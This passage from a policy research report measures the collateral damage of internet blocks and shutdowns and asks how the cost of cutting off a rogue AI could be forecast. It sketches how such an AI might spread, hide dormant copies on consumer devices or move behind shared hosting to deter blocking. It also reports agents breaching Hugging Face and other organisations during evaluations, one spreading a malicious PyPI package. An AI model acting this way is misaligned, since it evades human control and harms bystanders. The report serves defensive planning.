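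Each of these names adds only one to the Spanish total. The number of services affected could be large, but OONI's data do not show it. S3 has many addresses, so blocking some of them may cause only occasional failures, and nobody has recorded which Spanish firms were using the endpoints at the time.

Kashaf, Sekar and Agarwal measured part of this dependence in *Analyzing Third Party Service Dependencies in Modern Web Services* (2020). They examined the 100,000 most popular sites and three kinds of supplier: DNS companies, CDNs, and the certificate authorities that verify a site's identity. They called a dependence critical if the site had no alternative and could fail when the supplier did. They found that 89% of the sites depended critically on at least one outside supplier, and that the three largest suppliers of a given kind could affect between 50% and 70% of the sites. Indirect dependence,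 as when a site's CDN relies on an outside DNS company, increased the reach of some suppliers by up to 25 times.

These figures are for the failure of a whole supplier, and a block on a few of its addresses may leave enough others working. The study also doesn't cover logins, payments or code libraries. Measuring those would take more than a list of the outside servers each page contacts, because a page can work without some of them. For example, an online shop can usually keep selling if its advertising server is blocked, but not if the server that takes card details is.

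### Large outages as natural experiments

When a big cloud company has an outage, the services that depend on it fail in public. On 20 October 2025 a fault in Amazon's automated DNS system left one of its databases in Northern Virginia without an address, so other machines could not find it even though it was running. By Amazon's account, that fault lasted just under three hours, but the services that relied on the database did not recover until the following afternoon, Pacific time. The whole episode lasted about 15 hours and caused problems for Snapchat, the messaging app Signal and several British banks.

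Downdetector, a site that collects complaints from users, received more than 17 million reports. That count depends on how many people noticed a problem and cared enough to report it, and one person can complain about several services. CyberCube, a company that models cyber risk for insurers, estimated insured losses of $38 million to $581 million, a 15-fold range. Insured losses include only those of firms with a policy, and many policies pay for lost business only after a waiting period of several hours. The estimate is therefore useful to insurers but a poor guide to everyone else's losses.

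Cloudflare's network failed on 18 November 2025 after a file used by its bot detection grew too large for its software. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal in under six. ChatGPT and X were among the services affected. The failure also took down Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for telling people from bots, so users could not log in to some sites outside the network. On 5 December, another fault affected about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic for 25 minutes. The company published error rates and timings for both failures but no estimate of its customers' losses. There was also no loss estimate for Rostelecom's 29-minute fault in August 2026, only counts of complaints.

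These failures are good evidence of which services depend on a supplier, but much weaker evidence of what a deliberate block would cost.

A national block stops only the traffic that crosses the blocking networks, whereas an outage at a cloud company stops servers everywhere from reaching one another. If a Spanish customer's app connects to a server in Ireland that fetches files from S3, an S3 outage would break the app, but a block in Spain on S3 addresses would not affect it.

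A block can also slow a service instead of stopping it. During Russia's campaign against Telegram in 2018, Tripadvisor's availability in the country fell to 12.5% at times, and pages that did load took up to 23 seconds, according to The Next Web's *Russia blocking Telegram showed us how fragile the internet is* (2018). Data from an outage can't show how many customers give up when a page takes 23 seconds to load.

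Duration matters most. Context reports a cost of $16 million for Uganda's 101-hour shutdown in January 2026, which is $3.8 million a day multiplied by the length of the shutdown. Real losses are unlikely to rise so evenly. Most people can still make their purchases in the evening after a three-hour block, but after three weeks a small firm may have run out of cash, and Factnameh expects many in Iran to close for good. A long block also gives companies time to change hosts and users time to find VPNs, which reduces losses. Multiplying an hourly figure from an outage by the length of a block could therefore give an estimate that is too high or too low.

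Finally, engineers at Amazon and Cloudflare were working on the fault within minutes and telling customers about it. A firm on a blocked address may not know why its customers have disappeared, as happened to the Portuguese hosting company that Piracy Shield cut off for 16 days. An accidental failure of a few hours is a reasonable guide to the first few hours of a block that hits the same services, but a poor guide to the effects after that.

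### Harms that money estimates miss

West's total covers only GDP, and the paper lists other economic losses it leaves out, such as tax revenue and investor confidence. But some of the worst harms barely affect GDP. In March 2015, Pakistan turned off mobile networks around a military parade near Islamabad, in an area that included a major hospital, and being unable to reach a doctor has almost no effect on that day's GDP.

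Emergency calls are the clearest case of harm that lost output can understate. In September 2025 a firewall upgrade at Optus, an Australian phone company, stopped hundreds of emergency calls from getting through over about 13 hours, and officials linked deaths to the failure. Measured by lost output, the failure might appear less costly than a bad day for online shopping. Blocking a list of foreign web addresses should not affect emergency calls, because a phone company handles them on its own network, but a faulty rule in equipment that inspects all of the company's traffic might.

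Lost access to news is similarly hard to value. Iran's shutdown deprived most people of independent reporting during a war, while the authorities gave selected people full access. GDP would record only the missing news sites' advertising revenue, which is unrelated to the value of knowing whether a neighbourhood is safe. The names blocked in Spain included Ukrainian and Venezuelan news outlets and four national sites of the UN refugee agency. Few people in Spain may have tried to open them during a match, but for a refugee or an exile they could have been the most important sites on the list.

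Researchers could put a price on some of these harms, since governments routinely put a value on a prevented death when they plan roads. It is harder to establish how many deaths a block caused. Until someone can do that, it is more honest to report failed emergency calls, cancelled treatments and hours without news in their own units, alongside the cost in money.

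## Estimating the cost of a broad action against rogue AI beforehand

The counts and prices in the previous sections describe blocks and shutdowns that had already begun. A government deciding whether to cut off a rogue AI would need an estimate beforehand, while it could still choose a narrower action or none. Researchers have published several proposals for responding to a rogue AI since 2025, but the two that discuss the costs of acting at greatest length include no figures for those costs.

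### What has been proposed, and at what cost

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. One option is to shut down the global internet. Vermeer expects that without preparation this would cause "massive economic harm" and significantly harm people's well-being, because finance, public safety, traffic control and industrial control systems all rely on the internet. In this account, the size of the harm depends on which functions fail and for how long.

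Vermeer also doubts that a shutdown is feasible. The internet has few central points of failure, if any, so many organisations would have to act at once, most of them probably outside the United States. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove the copies, without the internet to help them organise the search. The shutdown would presumably have to last as long as the search, which makes its cost much harder to predict than that of a block with a fixed end.

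The paper leaves out local measures such as isolating part of a network, although Vermeer thinks they are probably critical to any strategy. Those measures have the most in common with the address blocks that researchers have measured.

People who rehearsed a rogue AI crisis asked for the missing estimate of collateral damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts. Playing senior members of the National Security Council, they faced a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's digital systems.

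Participants said the emergency measures they wanted would have significant social and economic side effects, but they didn't know how large. They had no list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, so they used the government's list of critical sectors instead. In every run, they questioned whether the country could carry out a wide shutdown. They called some measures "no-regret", including isolating data centres that might be compromised. They meant that these measures made sense whoever was behind the attack, not that isolation would do little harm to a data centre's other customers.

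*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) makes the decision to act depend on a forecast of the damage that acting would cause. The paper sorts responses into three classes. Class 0 measures affect one data centre at most. Class 1 measures restrict critical infrastructure, for example by shutting down networks or cloud regions. Class 2 measures shut down infrastructure such as the power supply, which would probably affect billions of people. The paper proposes using a class of measures only when the damage from the incident reaches roughly the damage that the measures would cause.

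That rule requires an estimate of the second quantity, and it ignores the chance that the measures fail. If an action costs *C* and has probability *q* of preventing a loss *L*, it is worth taking only if *qL* > *C*, or *L* > *C*/*q*. An action with a one-in-five chance of working is therefore worth taking only if the loss it would prevent is more than five times its cost. Vermeer's doubts about feasibility suggest that *q* would be low for a global shutdown.

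Cutting power to data centres is often suggested as a last resort. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that American officials could not do this both quickly and lawfully. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. Backup power also kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues find that current policy proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how to carry out the decision.

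China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Curi (2026) reports in the Axios article *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are privately preparing for the political aftermath of a catastrophe. Some members of Congress want a mandatory kill switch for advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every system.

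### The argument that the cost can be forecast

The missing figures don't show that a forecast is impossible. An argument that it is possible, reconstructed here from the way researchers count collateral damage, would need five premises:

1. The blocker knows which addresses it will block.
2. There is a current map from those addresses to the sites and people behind them.
3. Networks block what they are told to block.
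4. Researchers know which other services depend on the blocked ones.
5. The harm follows from the number of sites and people affected.

If all five were true, forecasting the cost would be a matter of looking up the addresses and adding up the results.

### Knowing which addresses to block

Whoever writes an order to block addresses has the list of addresses before anyone enforces it. In 2018, researchers could have counted the sites behind Russia's planned cloud blocks weeks ahead, because a leaked letter named 36 subnets. An AI may also be easier to locate than a pirate stream, since a large model needs specialised computers, many of them in data centres with known owners. Colgan and colleagues think officials would most want a power cut when a moderately dangerous system runs on identifiable hardware like this.

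But they also list the difficulty of locating the AI as one of five ways a shutdown order could fail. Gruetzemacher does not assume that authorities could identify the infrastructure an AI depends on, and thinks that indiscriminate disruption may be necessary and is perhaps likely. Gruetzemacher also expects a sudden jump in scale, because an incident too large to stop at one data centre would probably involve many more than two or three.

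A government knows what it will block if it orders 1,000 named addresses blocked, but not if its goal is to block whatever the AI is using.

### The spread when only the number of addresses is known

The Spanish data show how much less accurate a forecast is without the list of addresses to be blocked. Suppose officials expect to block 1,000 addresses but don't yet know which ones. The table shows 1,000 multiplied by the average number of affected domains per blocked address in four earlier cases.

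| Earlier case | Domains per blocked address | Forecast for 1,000 addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's campaign against Telegram, 2018 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Amazon's main network, Spain, 2026 | 2.7 | 2,700 |
| All networks, Spain, 2026 | 75 | 75,000 |
| Cloudflare's main network, Spain, 2026 | 226 | 226,000 |

The forecasts based on Amazon and Cloudflare differ by a factor of 84. The Russian figure is lower than both, partly because Evdokimov's estimate of 34,000 affected services covers only three Russian domain endings. The Amazon figure is too high for a block on whole cloud ranges, because cloud addresses that host no website are mostly missing from OONI's data. Applying the Amazon average to the 19 million addresses on Russia's list would give 51 million domains, more than five times the number that OONI looked up.

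Even a correct average of domains per address can be misleading, because a few addresses host most of the domains. On Vodafone's Spanish network, blocking two to six addresses typically affected more than 400,000 domains, which is an average of about 67,000 or more per address even when six were blocked.

In a simplified model, five of the 2,218 blocked Cloudflare addresses host 80,000 domains each, and the other 2,213 share the remaining 101,000, about 46 each. If officials block 100 of the 2,218 at random, multiplying 100 by the average number of domains per address gives a forecast of 22,600 affected domains. But there is a 79% chance that they miss all five crowded addresses and affect only about 4,600 domains. If they hit one, they affect about 85,000. The forecast is the average over many such blocks, but no single block would affect close to 22,600 domains.

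A forecaster who has the list of addresses can look up which domains use each one and doesn't need to rely on averages. Most of the spread in the table comes from not knowing the addresses.

### Mapping the addresses to bystanders

Researchers can keep the map current for websites because projects such as OpenINTEL repeat their DNS lookups every day. Addresses also seem to change hands slowly enough for a forecast to remain useful for a few days. In Italy, Sommese and colleagues found that owners had leased out 453 addresses after Piracy Shield blocked them, about 4% of the blocked addresses over 16 months. The true turnover was probably higher, because the researchers could not see every change of customer.

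A forecaster also has to make the lookups from the right country, so an action by many governments would need a separate scan for each country. The result depends on the list of domains too, as the very different counts for Squarespace's addresses showed. A forecast should state which list it uses, and anyone who checks it later should use the same one.

Governments have little data on how many people share an IP address, because the best estimates come from large CDNs' own traffic, which governments can't see. If copies of a rogue AI were running on home computers, blocking their addresses would mostly affect other subscribers who share those addresses, and a forecast based on DNS would miss almost all of them.

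The premise therefore holds for websites over days or weeks, but not for users.

### Whether networks carry out the block

In Spain, seven networks blocked the same address around the same matches for months, and Telefónica did so on almost every match weekend. Several large providers can therefore apply a changing blocklist at short notice, at least when a court has ordered it.

But the providers didn't apply the blocking equally. OONI recorded 144 hours with more than 400,000 affected domains on Telefónica's network and 103 such hours on Orange's, 72% as many. Vodafone blocked at irregular intervals. Some of the difference may come from how often volunteers ran tests on each network. The gaps were larger among Russian providers in 2019 and at the European internet exchange, where networks discarded only about half of the packets they had been asked to drop.

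If the only error providers make is failing to block, an exposure estimate overstates the damage, often by a factor of about two. A forecaster could correct for this by multiplying the estimate by the share of users whose providers are expected to comply. This correction doesn't account for providers blocking things they weren't told to block, as happened when Russian companies fed DNS answers straight into their filters.

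Uncertainty about compliance adds a modest error to the cost estimate for a short national block. The error would be large for a global shutdown, which depends on companies and governments that have never rehearsed it together. The effects of a power cut are similarly hard to predict. If a utility cut off a whole district to stop one data centre, the data centre might keep running on its own generators while homes without generators lost power.

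### Dependencies

Researchers have measured some dependencies on a large scale, such as popular sites' reliance on outside DNS, CDN and certificate companies. A forecaster could add data on which outside servers each page contacts and which services failed in large cloud outages.

These methods miss the dependencies that matter most in an emergency, such as a hospital's link to its supplier or the traffic inside a company's network. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks. If so, shutting down AI services or the data centres that run them could disable systems that worked without AI a few years earlier. A map of these dependencies would quickly go out of date, and the participants in RAND's exercise didn't have one.

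Two incidents in July 2026 show how shared platforms complicate such estimates. During a cyber evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model's malicious package on PyPI, the public index for Python code, ran on 15 systems.

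Many unrelated companies rely on each platform. The published figures count attacking agents and affected machines, so they don't measure how much the response harmed other users. If a government had blocked PyPI to stop the package from spreading, a count of blocked domains would have risen by only one or two, but any company in the country whose software fetches Python packages automatically could have had failures it didn't understand.

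A forecast of the collateral damage from a broad action will usually be too low, because some dependencies are still unknown and the forecast leaves them out.

### From the count to the harm

When two blocks cover similar kinds of sites for a similar time, the one that affects ten times as many sites probably does more harm. Counting affected sites can help officials choose between two versions of the same action, such as a block with or without the addresses that host the most sites. A 2023 European Union Intellectual Property Office paper, summarised by OONI, recommended leaving shared-hosting addresses out of blocks on pirate broadcasts. Officials could follow that advice without estimating the monetary cost of a block.

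Estimating the cost of a broad action beforehand is much harder. For the same day in Iran, the two main methods of estimating the cost of a shutdown gave figures that differed by a factor of 47, and neither method fits a partial block. An action against a rogue AI also raises two difficulties that ordinary blocks don't.

One unknown is how long the action would last. Spanish providers know when a match ends, but nobody would know how long it would take to remove a rogue AI. Gruetzemacher argues that authorities should keep containment measures in place until they have verified that the threat is neutralised, because lifting them earlier would restore the original danger. The paper also describes how an AI might hide dormant copies on consumer devices and restart when conditions improved, so verification could take a long time. Losses also don't rise evenly with time, as the previous section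 explained, so a forecaster can't simply multiply a daily figure by a guessed number of days.

The estimate also depends on the baseline, because the cost of the action is the difference between the losses with it and the losses without it. The executives in Curi's report expect a catastrophe that cuts off banking, internet access, power or water. If the AI had already taken the banks offline, that outage wouldn't count toward the cost of a network shutdown. The cost could be small if the AI had already done most of the damage, but very large if the shutdown stopped engineers from coordinating repairs.

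Acting on a false alarm would also incur the cost. For this reason, Gruetzemacher considers automatic circuit breakers, which cut connections when a measurement crosses a threshold, mostly unsuitable for the most drastic measures. Suppose a national circuit breaker cost €500 million each time it cut the network and was expected to trip by mistake once in 20 years. Its false alarms would cost €25 million a year on average. If the true cost per cut were 47 times higher, they would cost more than €1 billion a year.

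### How the errors combine

The errors multiply, so the widest range dominates. Take a fixed list of addresses, and suppose that compliance is uncertain by a factor of two. The share of affected names that are working bystander sites is uncertain by a factor of 13, as in Italy, where the count ran from 510 to 6,497. The price is uncertain by a factor of 47, borrowed from the Iranian comparison for lack of anything better. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is

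exp √((ln 2)² + (ln 13)² + (ln 47)²) ≈ 108

The highest plausible cost is then about 100 times the lowest. Knowing compliance perfectly would only reduce that factor to about 102. If officials knew only the number of addresses, the factor of 84 between Amazon and Cloudflare would widen the range to more than 600. Although the inputs are rough, the calculation shows that checking a sample of sites and improving the price estimate would narrow the range far more than monitoring providers would.

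### A target that moves

A forecast also assumes that the target stays where it is. Telegram quickly broke that assumption in 2018 by moving to foreign clouds, and the blocks followed it there. The European Union Intellectual Property Office's paper likewise notes that pirates can escape an address block by quickly moving to new addresses. In these cases people decided to move the service, but a rogue AI could make that decision itself, and much faster.

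If a rogue AI moved to shared infrastructure, both the addresses to block and the collateral damage would change. Suppose officials plan to block 1,000 Amazon addresses and forecast that this will affect 2,700 domains. Before the block begins, the AI moves one of its services behind a Cloudflare address shared by 67,000 domains. Adding that one address to the list raises the total to about 70,000 affected domains, about 26 times the forecast.

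An AI might move to shared hosting simply because it is cheap and easy to use, or deliberately, because authorities may hesitate to harm bystanders. The deliberate move resembles a known technique for evading censorship, which routes forbidden traffic through services that a government is reluctant to block. Gruetzemacher warns that a sophisticated AI may have spread across consumer devices and other systems that authorities can't easily target. In that case, much of the collateral damage would fall on households.

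Officials could forecast a range of moves the AI might make instead of relying on one list. For example, they could calculate the collateral damage from blocking each of the ten largest CDNs if the AI moved there, and decide in advance which ones they would refuse to block. The calculation requires only DNS data, but it can't show which move the AI would make. If officials published their refusals, the AI could learn which networks it could use without being blocked.

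### Whether bystanders deter blockers

The protection works only if blockers care about bystanders, and their record is mixed. Chai, Ghafari and Houmansadr (2019), in *On the Importance of Encrypted-SNI (ESNI) to Censorship Circumvention*, found that China had blocked 47 Cloudflare addresses even though other sites shared them. In 2018 Russia kept millions of cloud addresses on its blocklist after the head of its regulator admitted that unrelated companies used some of them. Spain's match-day blocks have continued for more than a year despite public complaints from affected companies.

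There is also evidence of restraint. Forty-seven is small compared with the 2,218 Cloudflare addresses that the Spanish blocks alone reached, and a censor indifferent to bystanders could have blocked far more. China later repaired nine of its ten worst DNS rules, and Russia cut its list from about 19 million addresses to 3.7 million in less than two months. Russia may have made those cuts because of complaints, or only because the campaign had failed. If complaints did lead to these corrections, bystanders had more influence after a block than before it.

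These cases all come from blocks that went ahead. If a government considered a block but dropped it because too many sites shared the address, measurement platforms would not record it. The cases therefore probably understate how often concern about harming bystanders deters blocking.

It is also unclear how well the evidence applies to rogue AI. A government that believed an AI threatened many lives would presumably accept far more collateral damage than one enforcing broadcasting rights. But Gruetzemacher expects leaders to hesitate over drastic measures unless they are confident that the harm would be manageable, and recommends making food, medical and power supplies more resilient partly for that reason. A credible forecast could also reduce this hesitation if it showed that a particular action would do less harm than leaders feared. If it showed that the action would do more harm, they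 would have a reason to prepare before a crisis or to choose a narrower action.

### What can be forecast, and how closely

The table grades the possible forecasts. The grades are inferences from censorship, copyright and security blocks, not from any action against an AI.

| Accuracy | What could be forecast |
|---|---|
| Within a factor of a few | Domains exposed by a fixed list of addresses that one country blocks for a few hours or days |
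| | Names caught by a DNS rule whose text is known |
| | Direct customers of one named data centre, if its operator shares its records |
| Within orders of magnitude | Domains exposed when officials know only the number of addresses |
| | Money lost through any of the blocks above |
| | Money lost per day in a national shutdown of a few days |
| Not at all | Total cost of pursuing an AI that keeps moving |
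| | Total cost of a global shutdown with no end date |
| | Deaths caused by any broad action |

The first group contains only counts of what a block would reach. A forecaster could produce these counts in an afternoon from the block list and recent DNS data, and could quickly redo them for a shorter list. The counts would probably be most useful for identifying the few addresses where blocking would do most of the damage, because officials could then take them off the list or find a narrower way to block the targets there.

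In the second group, a forecast can still rule out some options. If an action would cost between €1 million and €100 million and the threat could plausibly cost billions, the decision is the same anywhere in that range, provided the action has a fair chance of working.

For the third group, a forecaster could at best set an upper limit. For instance, the output lost in one day of a global shutdown can't exceed the world's output for that day. But that limit doesn't account for the shutdown's length, deaths, or damage that continues after the network returns, so officials can't use it to judge whether the shutdown would be worse than the AI.

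## Estimating the cost while the action is under way

A forecast rests on assumptions about compliance and dependencies that nobody can check until the action begins and officials can observe what fails. A real-time estimate is one that arrives soon enough to change or reverse the action, so how fast it must be depends on how long the action lasts. If a block lasts *T* hours, and officials need *d* hours to collect data, estimate the damage and lift the block, they can prevent at most (*T* − *d*)/*T* of the disruption. With a two-hour delay, they can prevent up to a third of the disruption from a three-hour match block and up to about 99% from a ten-day block.

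Past measurements have been far slower. For example, OONI's count for Spain came more than a year after the match-day blocks began, although users had been complaining on Reddit and Cloudflare's forum throughout.

### How soon each signal arrives

Two monitors little used so far in this report are designed to detect disruptions quickly. IODA (Internet Outage Detection and Analysis), a project at the Georgia Institute of Technology, tracks internet outages by country, region and network. Cloudflare Radar publishes trends in the traffic that reaches Cloudflare and flags unusual drops.

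| Signal | How soon data arrive | Coverage | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OONI | As soon as volunteers submit results | Sites that volunteers test | Addresses nobody happens to test |
| Censored Planet | As each test finishes, but tests of a site may be days apart | About 2,000 sites | Short blocks, and most address blocks |
| IODA | Every 5–10 minutes; Google's data at least two hours late | Countries, regions, networks | Blocks on particular sites |
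| Cloudflare Radar | Automatic alert, then a check by hand | Countries and networks | Losses too small to change total traffic |
| Complaint sites such as Downdetector | Within 40 minutes in Russia's August 2026 outage | Services with many users | Small sites, and systems the public never sees |
| Providers' own records | Possibly minutes | All of a provider's customers | Outsiders cannot see them |

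Most of the delay in OONI's data comes from waiting for somebody to run a test. OONI's *From Heuristics to Anonymous Credentials* reports that only 0.82% of 34.4 million measurements from March 2025 had a start time more than an hour from their submission time, and some of those came from devices with wrong clocks. But OONI's automatic detector of new blocks covers little more than social media and messaging sites. It also issues a separate alert for each network, site and type of block, so one national block can produce about 1,800 alerts. A live count of bystanders would therefore require querying the measurements directly.

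According to M-Lab (2025), an open platform for internet speed tests, Censored Planet now processes its results immediately instead of once a day. However, it runs the tests infrequently. In 2023 Sundara Raman and colleagues described the schedule as "bi-weekly", which could mean twice a week or every two weeks. Even at twice a week, a given test has only about a 4% chance of falling within a three-hour block.

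Providers' records would be the most complete source. A router that drops packets bound for a blocked address could count the packets and the customers who sent them. None of the studies of Spain, Italy or Russia had such counts. Dropped packets don't identify the site a customer wanted, so the count would include both people trying to reach a pirate stream and people trying to reach a pharmacy at the same address. The provider could separate most of them by matching the packets to its DNS records, but it would have to log which customers look up which sites.

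A CDN could measure the loss of traffic by comparing the requests it receives from each internet provider before and after a block starts. Cloudflare Radar publishes traffic data by country and network, but that data is too coarse to show which customers' sites lost visitors.

### Why outage monitors miss partial blocks

APNIC's *IODA* (2024) describes the three main signals IODA uses. IODA checks which networks are announcing routes to their addresses. It sends pings (short messages that ask for a reply) to addresses around the world every ten minutes. It also records the unsolicited traffic that reaches about 500,000 unused addresses, since a region that stops sending any has probably gone offline.

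None of these would change during a Spanish match. Spanish networks still announce their routes, and Spanish home connections still answer pings from abroad. The block affects only traffic between Spanish customers and certain addresses at companies such as Cloudflare, and IODA doesn't test that path. M-Lab's *OMG User Guide*, which four measurement groups wrote together, lists IODA as unable to detect the blocking of a specific website. IODA also treats a group of 256 neighbouring addresses as online if a single one replies, so a network can look healthy while most of it is cut off.

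Larger disruptions can escape too. Cheek, Bischof and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in the Record*, examined 73 national shutdowns since 2022 that the digital rights group Access Now had reported and IODA's list of events lacked. In a few cases IODA's alerts had fired and nobody had written up the event. Others left little trace in its main signals:

- In Senegal in July 2023, traffic from two providers fell almost to zero while the national total hardly changed. At one of them, Sudatel, IODA could observe only 10 or 11 groups of addresses, compared with about 540 at the country's largest provider.
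- In Sudan in June 2022, Google searches collapsed for about two hours a day, but routes and ping replies barely moved.
- In Ukraine in November 2024, ping replies fell to about 90% of normal for several days, which was too small a drop to trigger an alert.

Traffic data did better in Senegal and Sudan because they record what people do. They still might not show a block on a few Cloudflare addresses, since people would keep searching Google. Radar may also discard some real losses, because Cloudflare marks an anomaly as a false positive if its staff cannot confirm it in several data sources, and a partial block may be visible in only one.

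### The chance that volunteers catch a block

OONI's Spanish study required at least two tests of an address on the same network within an hour. Suppose tests of an address arrive independently at an average of λ an hour. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes such arrivals, the chance of at least two tests in an hour is

1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

The last column of the table is for an official who starts with even odds that a network is blocking the address. It shows the odds after an hour in which OONI's rule detected nothing, assuming that every test of a blocked address fails and that the rule never raises a false alarm.

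| Average tests per hour | Caught in a given hour | Caught in at least one of three hours | Chance of a block after one quiet hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 5% | 50% |
| 1 | 26% | 60% | 42% |
| 3 | 80% | 99% | 17% |

At 0.2 tests an hour, an hour without a detection provides almost no information, since it lowers the probability of a block only from 50% to 49.6%. A 95% chance of detecting a block within an hour requires an average of about 4.7 tests in that hour. Pooling tests over a three-hour match, instead of checking each hour separately, raises the chance of detection from 5% to 12% at 0.2 tests an hour and from 60% to 80% at one test an hour, but the result comes only after the match ends.

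Real tests are less independent than the formula assumes, because a volunteer's app works through a list and may test several sites at one address within minutes. If tests always came in threes, an average of three tests an hour would give a 63% chance of detection instead of 80%. All three failures would also come from one device, and its own connection might have caused them.

A researcher who knows how often volunteers test each address can correct for missed blocks by weighting each detected address by the inverse of its probability of detection. At three tests an hour, a detected address counts as 1.25 addresses. At 0.2 tests an hour, it counts as 57, so a single false alarm could dominate the total. Addresses that nobody tests still add nothing to the total.

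Volunteers most often test addresses that host many domains, so a live count would first include the blocks that affect the most domains. It would be slowest to include a block on a hospital's or card processor's own address, which may serve no listed site.

OONI printed the number of tests under each chart, along with how many of the addresses it ever found blocked were being tested at the time, so readers could judge how much a period without detected failures meant. Officials running a block have the full list of blocked addresses, so they could publish how many are being tested while the block is in force. If volunteers had tested only 40 of 1,000 blocked addresses, finding no failures would mean little.

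### When the action cuts off its own measurements

A broad action can disconnect the people who would report the damage. OONI's data from Tanzania stopped during a nationwide shutdown in late October 2025. According to M-Lab's guide, a gap like this may indicate a shutdown only if test volume was steady beforehand and other sources agree.

A partial loss of volunteers is more misleading than a total loss, because the remaining data look normal. Suppose an action takes 30% of a country's volunteers offline, and 10% of the tests run by the rest fail. The published data show a 10% failure rate, but the true rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. Some volunteers may store their results and upload them later, which corrects the historical record. But OONI's detector ignores results that arrive after it has processed the hour they come from, so they would not improve the live estimate.

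The blocking could also cut off access to the archive of measurements. OONI publishes its raw data on Amazon's S3, and the domain names affected in Spain included several S3 endpoints. Analysts in a country that blocked Amazon's IP addresses might have to get the data through someone abroad.

### Separating the block's damage from the attack's

An action against a rogue AI would probably happen during attacks, and both could break the same services. A bank's app might fail because an attacker had flooded it with traffic, because the block had cut off a company that checks its logins, or because the bank's engineers had disconnected it as a precaution. Customers would report the same problem in each case.

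APNIC states that IODA, an outage monitor, cannot determine the cause of an outage by itself. When Papua New Guinea's connections dropped for most of a day in January 2024, IODA's team relied on news reports to attribute the outage to riot damage rather than a government order. War makes the data even harder to interpret. Palestine, Ukraine, Myanmar and Sudan account for 31 of the 73 shutdowns that Cheek and colleagues examined. In one Sudanese case, ping replies fell from 90% to 40% over six days, with no sudden drop to mark the start.

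For its own alerts, OONI recommends checking whether the same site failed in other countries in the same hour. If a bank's site also fails in countries that aren't blocking anything, it is probably under attack or broken. This check wouldn't work during a worldwide action, because there would be no uninvolved country to compare against.

### Forged reports

Anyone can submit results to OONI, including false ones. OONI's *Probe Security Without Identification* describes an attacker who sends small amounts of false data from many networks over a long period to discredit the dataset. During an emergency, forgery could work faster, since invented failures might persuade officials to lift a block. Under the rule in the Spanish study, two forged failures within an hour could mark an address as blocked. For a crowded address, that would add tens of thousands of domains to the live total.

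OONI has looked for forged measurements and found few signs of them. Over three days in March 2025, 7.41% of 16,139 check-ins reported a country or network that didn't match the device's actual address. Most of these seemed to come from VPN users, and OONI found no significant volume of mismatches that pointed to tampering. This check would miss someone who reported their true location but invented the results. OONI also searched for unusual volumes and found an unofficial version of the app that submitted about 200 website tests a minute, all labelled as coming from China. OONI considers that rate unrealistic and has not identified the software's source.

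OONI's server signs an anonymous credential that stays on the volunteer's device and records the device's age and how many results it has sent. With each submission, the device proves that both figures fall within a required range without revealing the exact figures or a permanent identity. If results from one network look suspicious, OONI can require, for example, that the device be at least a year old and have sent 1,000 earlier measurements. Results that don't meet the rule are kept but marked as unverified or failed, so a researcher can calculate the damage with and without them.

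A rule that sets aside newcomers' reports would work less well in a crisis. It would exclude many honest reports from people who installed the app because their sites had stopped working, just when those reports were most useful. An attacker who had prepared a year earlier would still pass. OONI also wants a person to review suspected forgeries before it acts on them, which may take too long for a live estimate.

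Complaint sites are probably easier to manipulate, since a complaint requires no test. *Troll Patrol* addresses a similar weakness in reports that censors have blocked Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the network. It also uses anonymous credentials, because tying reports to names would expose the people who file them.

### Baselines and scheduled tests

Before the action starts, researchers have to collect much of the data that would improve a live estimate. They need to know which sites use which addresses, how many tests normally arrive from each network, and how many payments or bookings normally go through in each hour of the week. M-Lab already detects general throttling by comparing current speeds with past ones for the same country or provider. OONI had no DNS baseline for most of the Spanish matches it studied.

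A baseline that includes earlier blocks can hide the damage from a new one. Cheek and colleagues found that about 40% of national shutdowns recur at intervals of roughly 24 hours, so software that compares today with yesterday may mistake a shutdown for the normal pattern. Weekly comparisons may likewise miss blocks imposed during weekend matches. Researchers have to remove known blocks from the baseline or collect it before the first one.

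Running tests on a regular schedule would help as much as running more of them. Two tests scheduled for every hour always satisfy OONI's minimum, while random tests averaging two an hour satisfy it in only 59% of hours. Volunteers happened to test one Cloudflare address during every Spanish match, which gave OONI something close to a schedule for that address.

Extending this to hospitals and payment systems is a proposal, not an established practice. Each participating hospital or payment company would provide a test address that accepts dummy bookings or card payments, and devices on the main networks would try it every ten minutes. For 1,000 such services, each network would run 144,000 tests a day, about 13% of the number OONI received daily worldwide in March 2025. The tests would have to use the same suppliers as real transactions, or they would succeed while customers' payments failed.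 The list of services would probably have to stay secret because attackers could use it to choose targets, so outsiders could not check how well it was chosen.

### Staged blocks

Officials could also ask one provider to start blocking an hour after the others and use that provider for comparison. This is a proposal, but uneven enforcement has allowed similar comparisons by accident. In Senegal, the contrast between Sudatel and the country's largest provider suggested that the shutdown applied only to certain companies. In Spain, Mas Orange started blocking late, which allowed a similar comparison.

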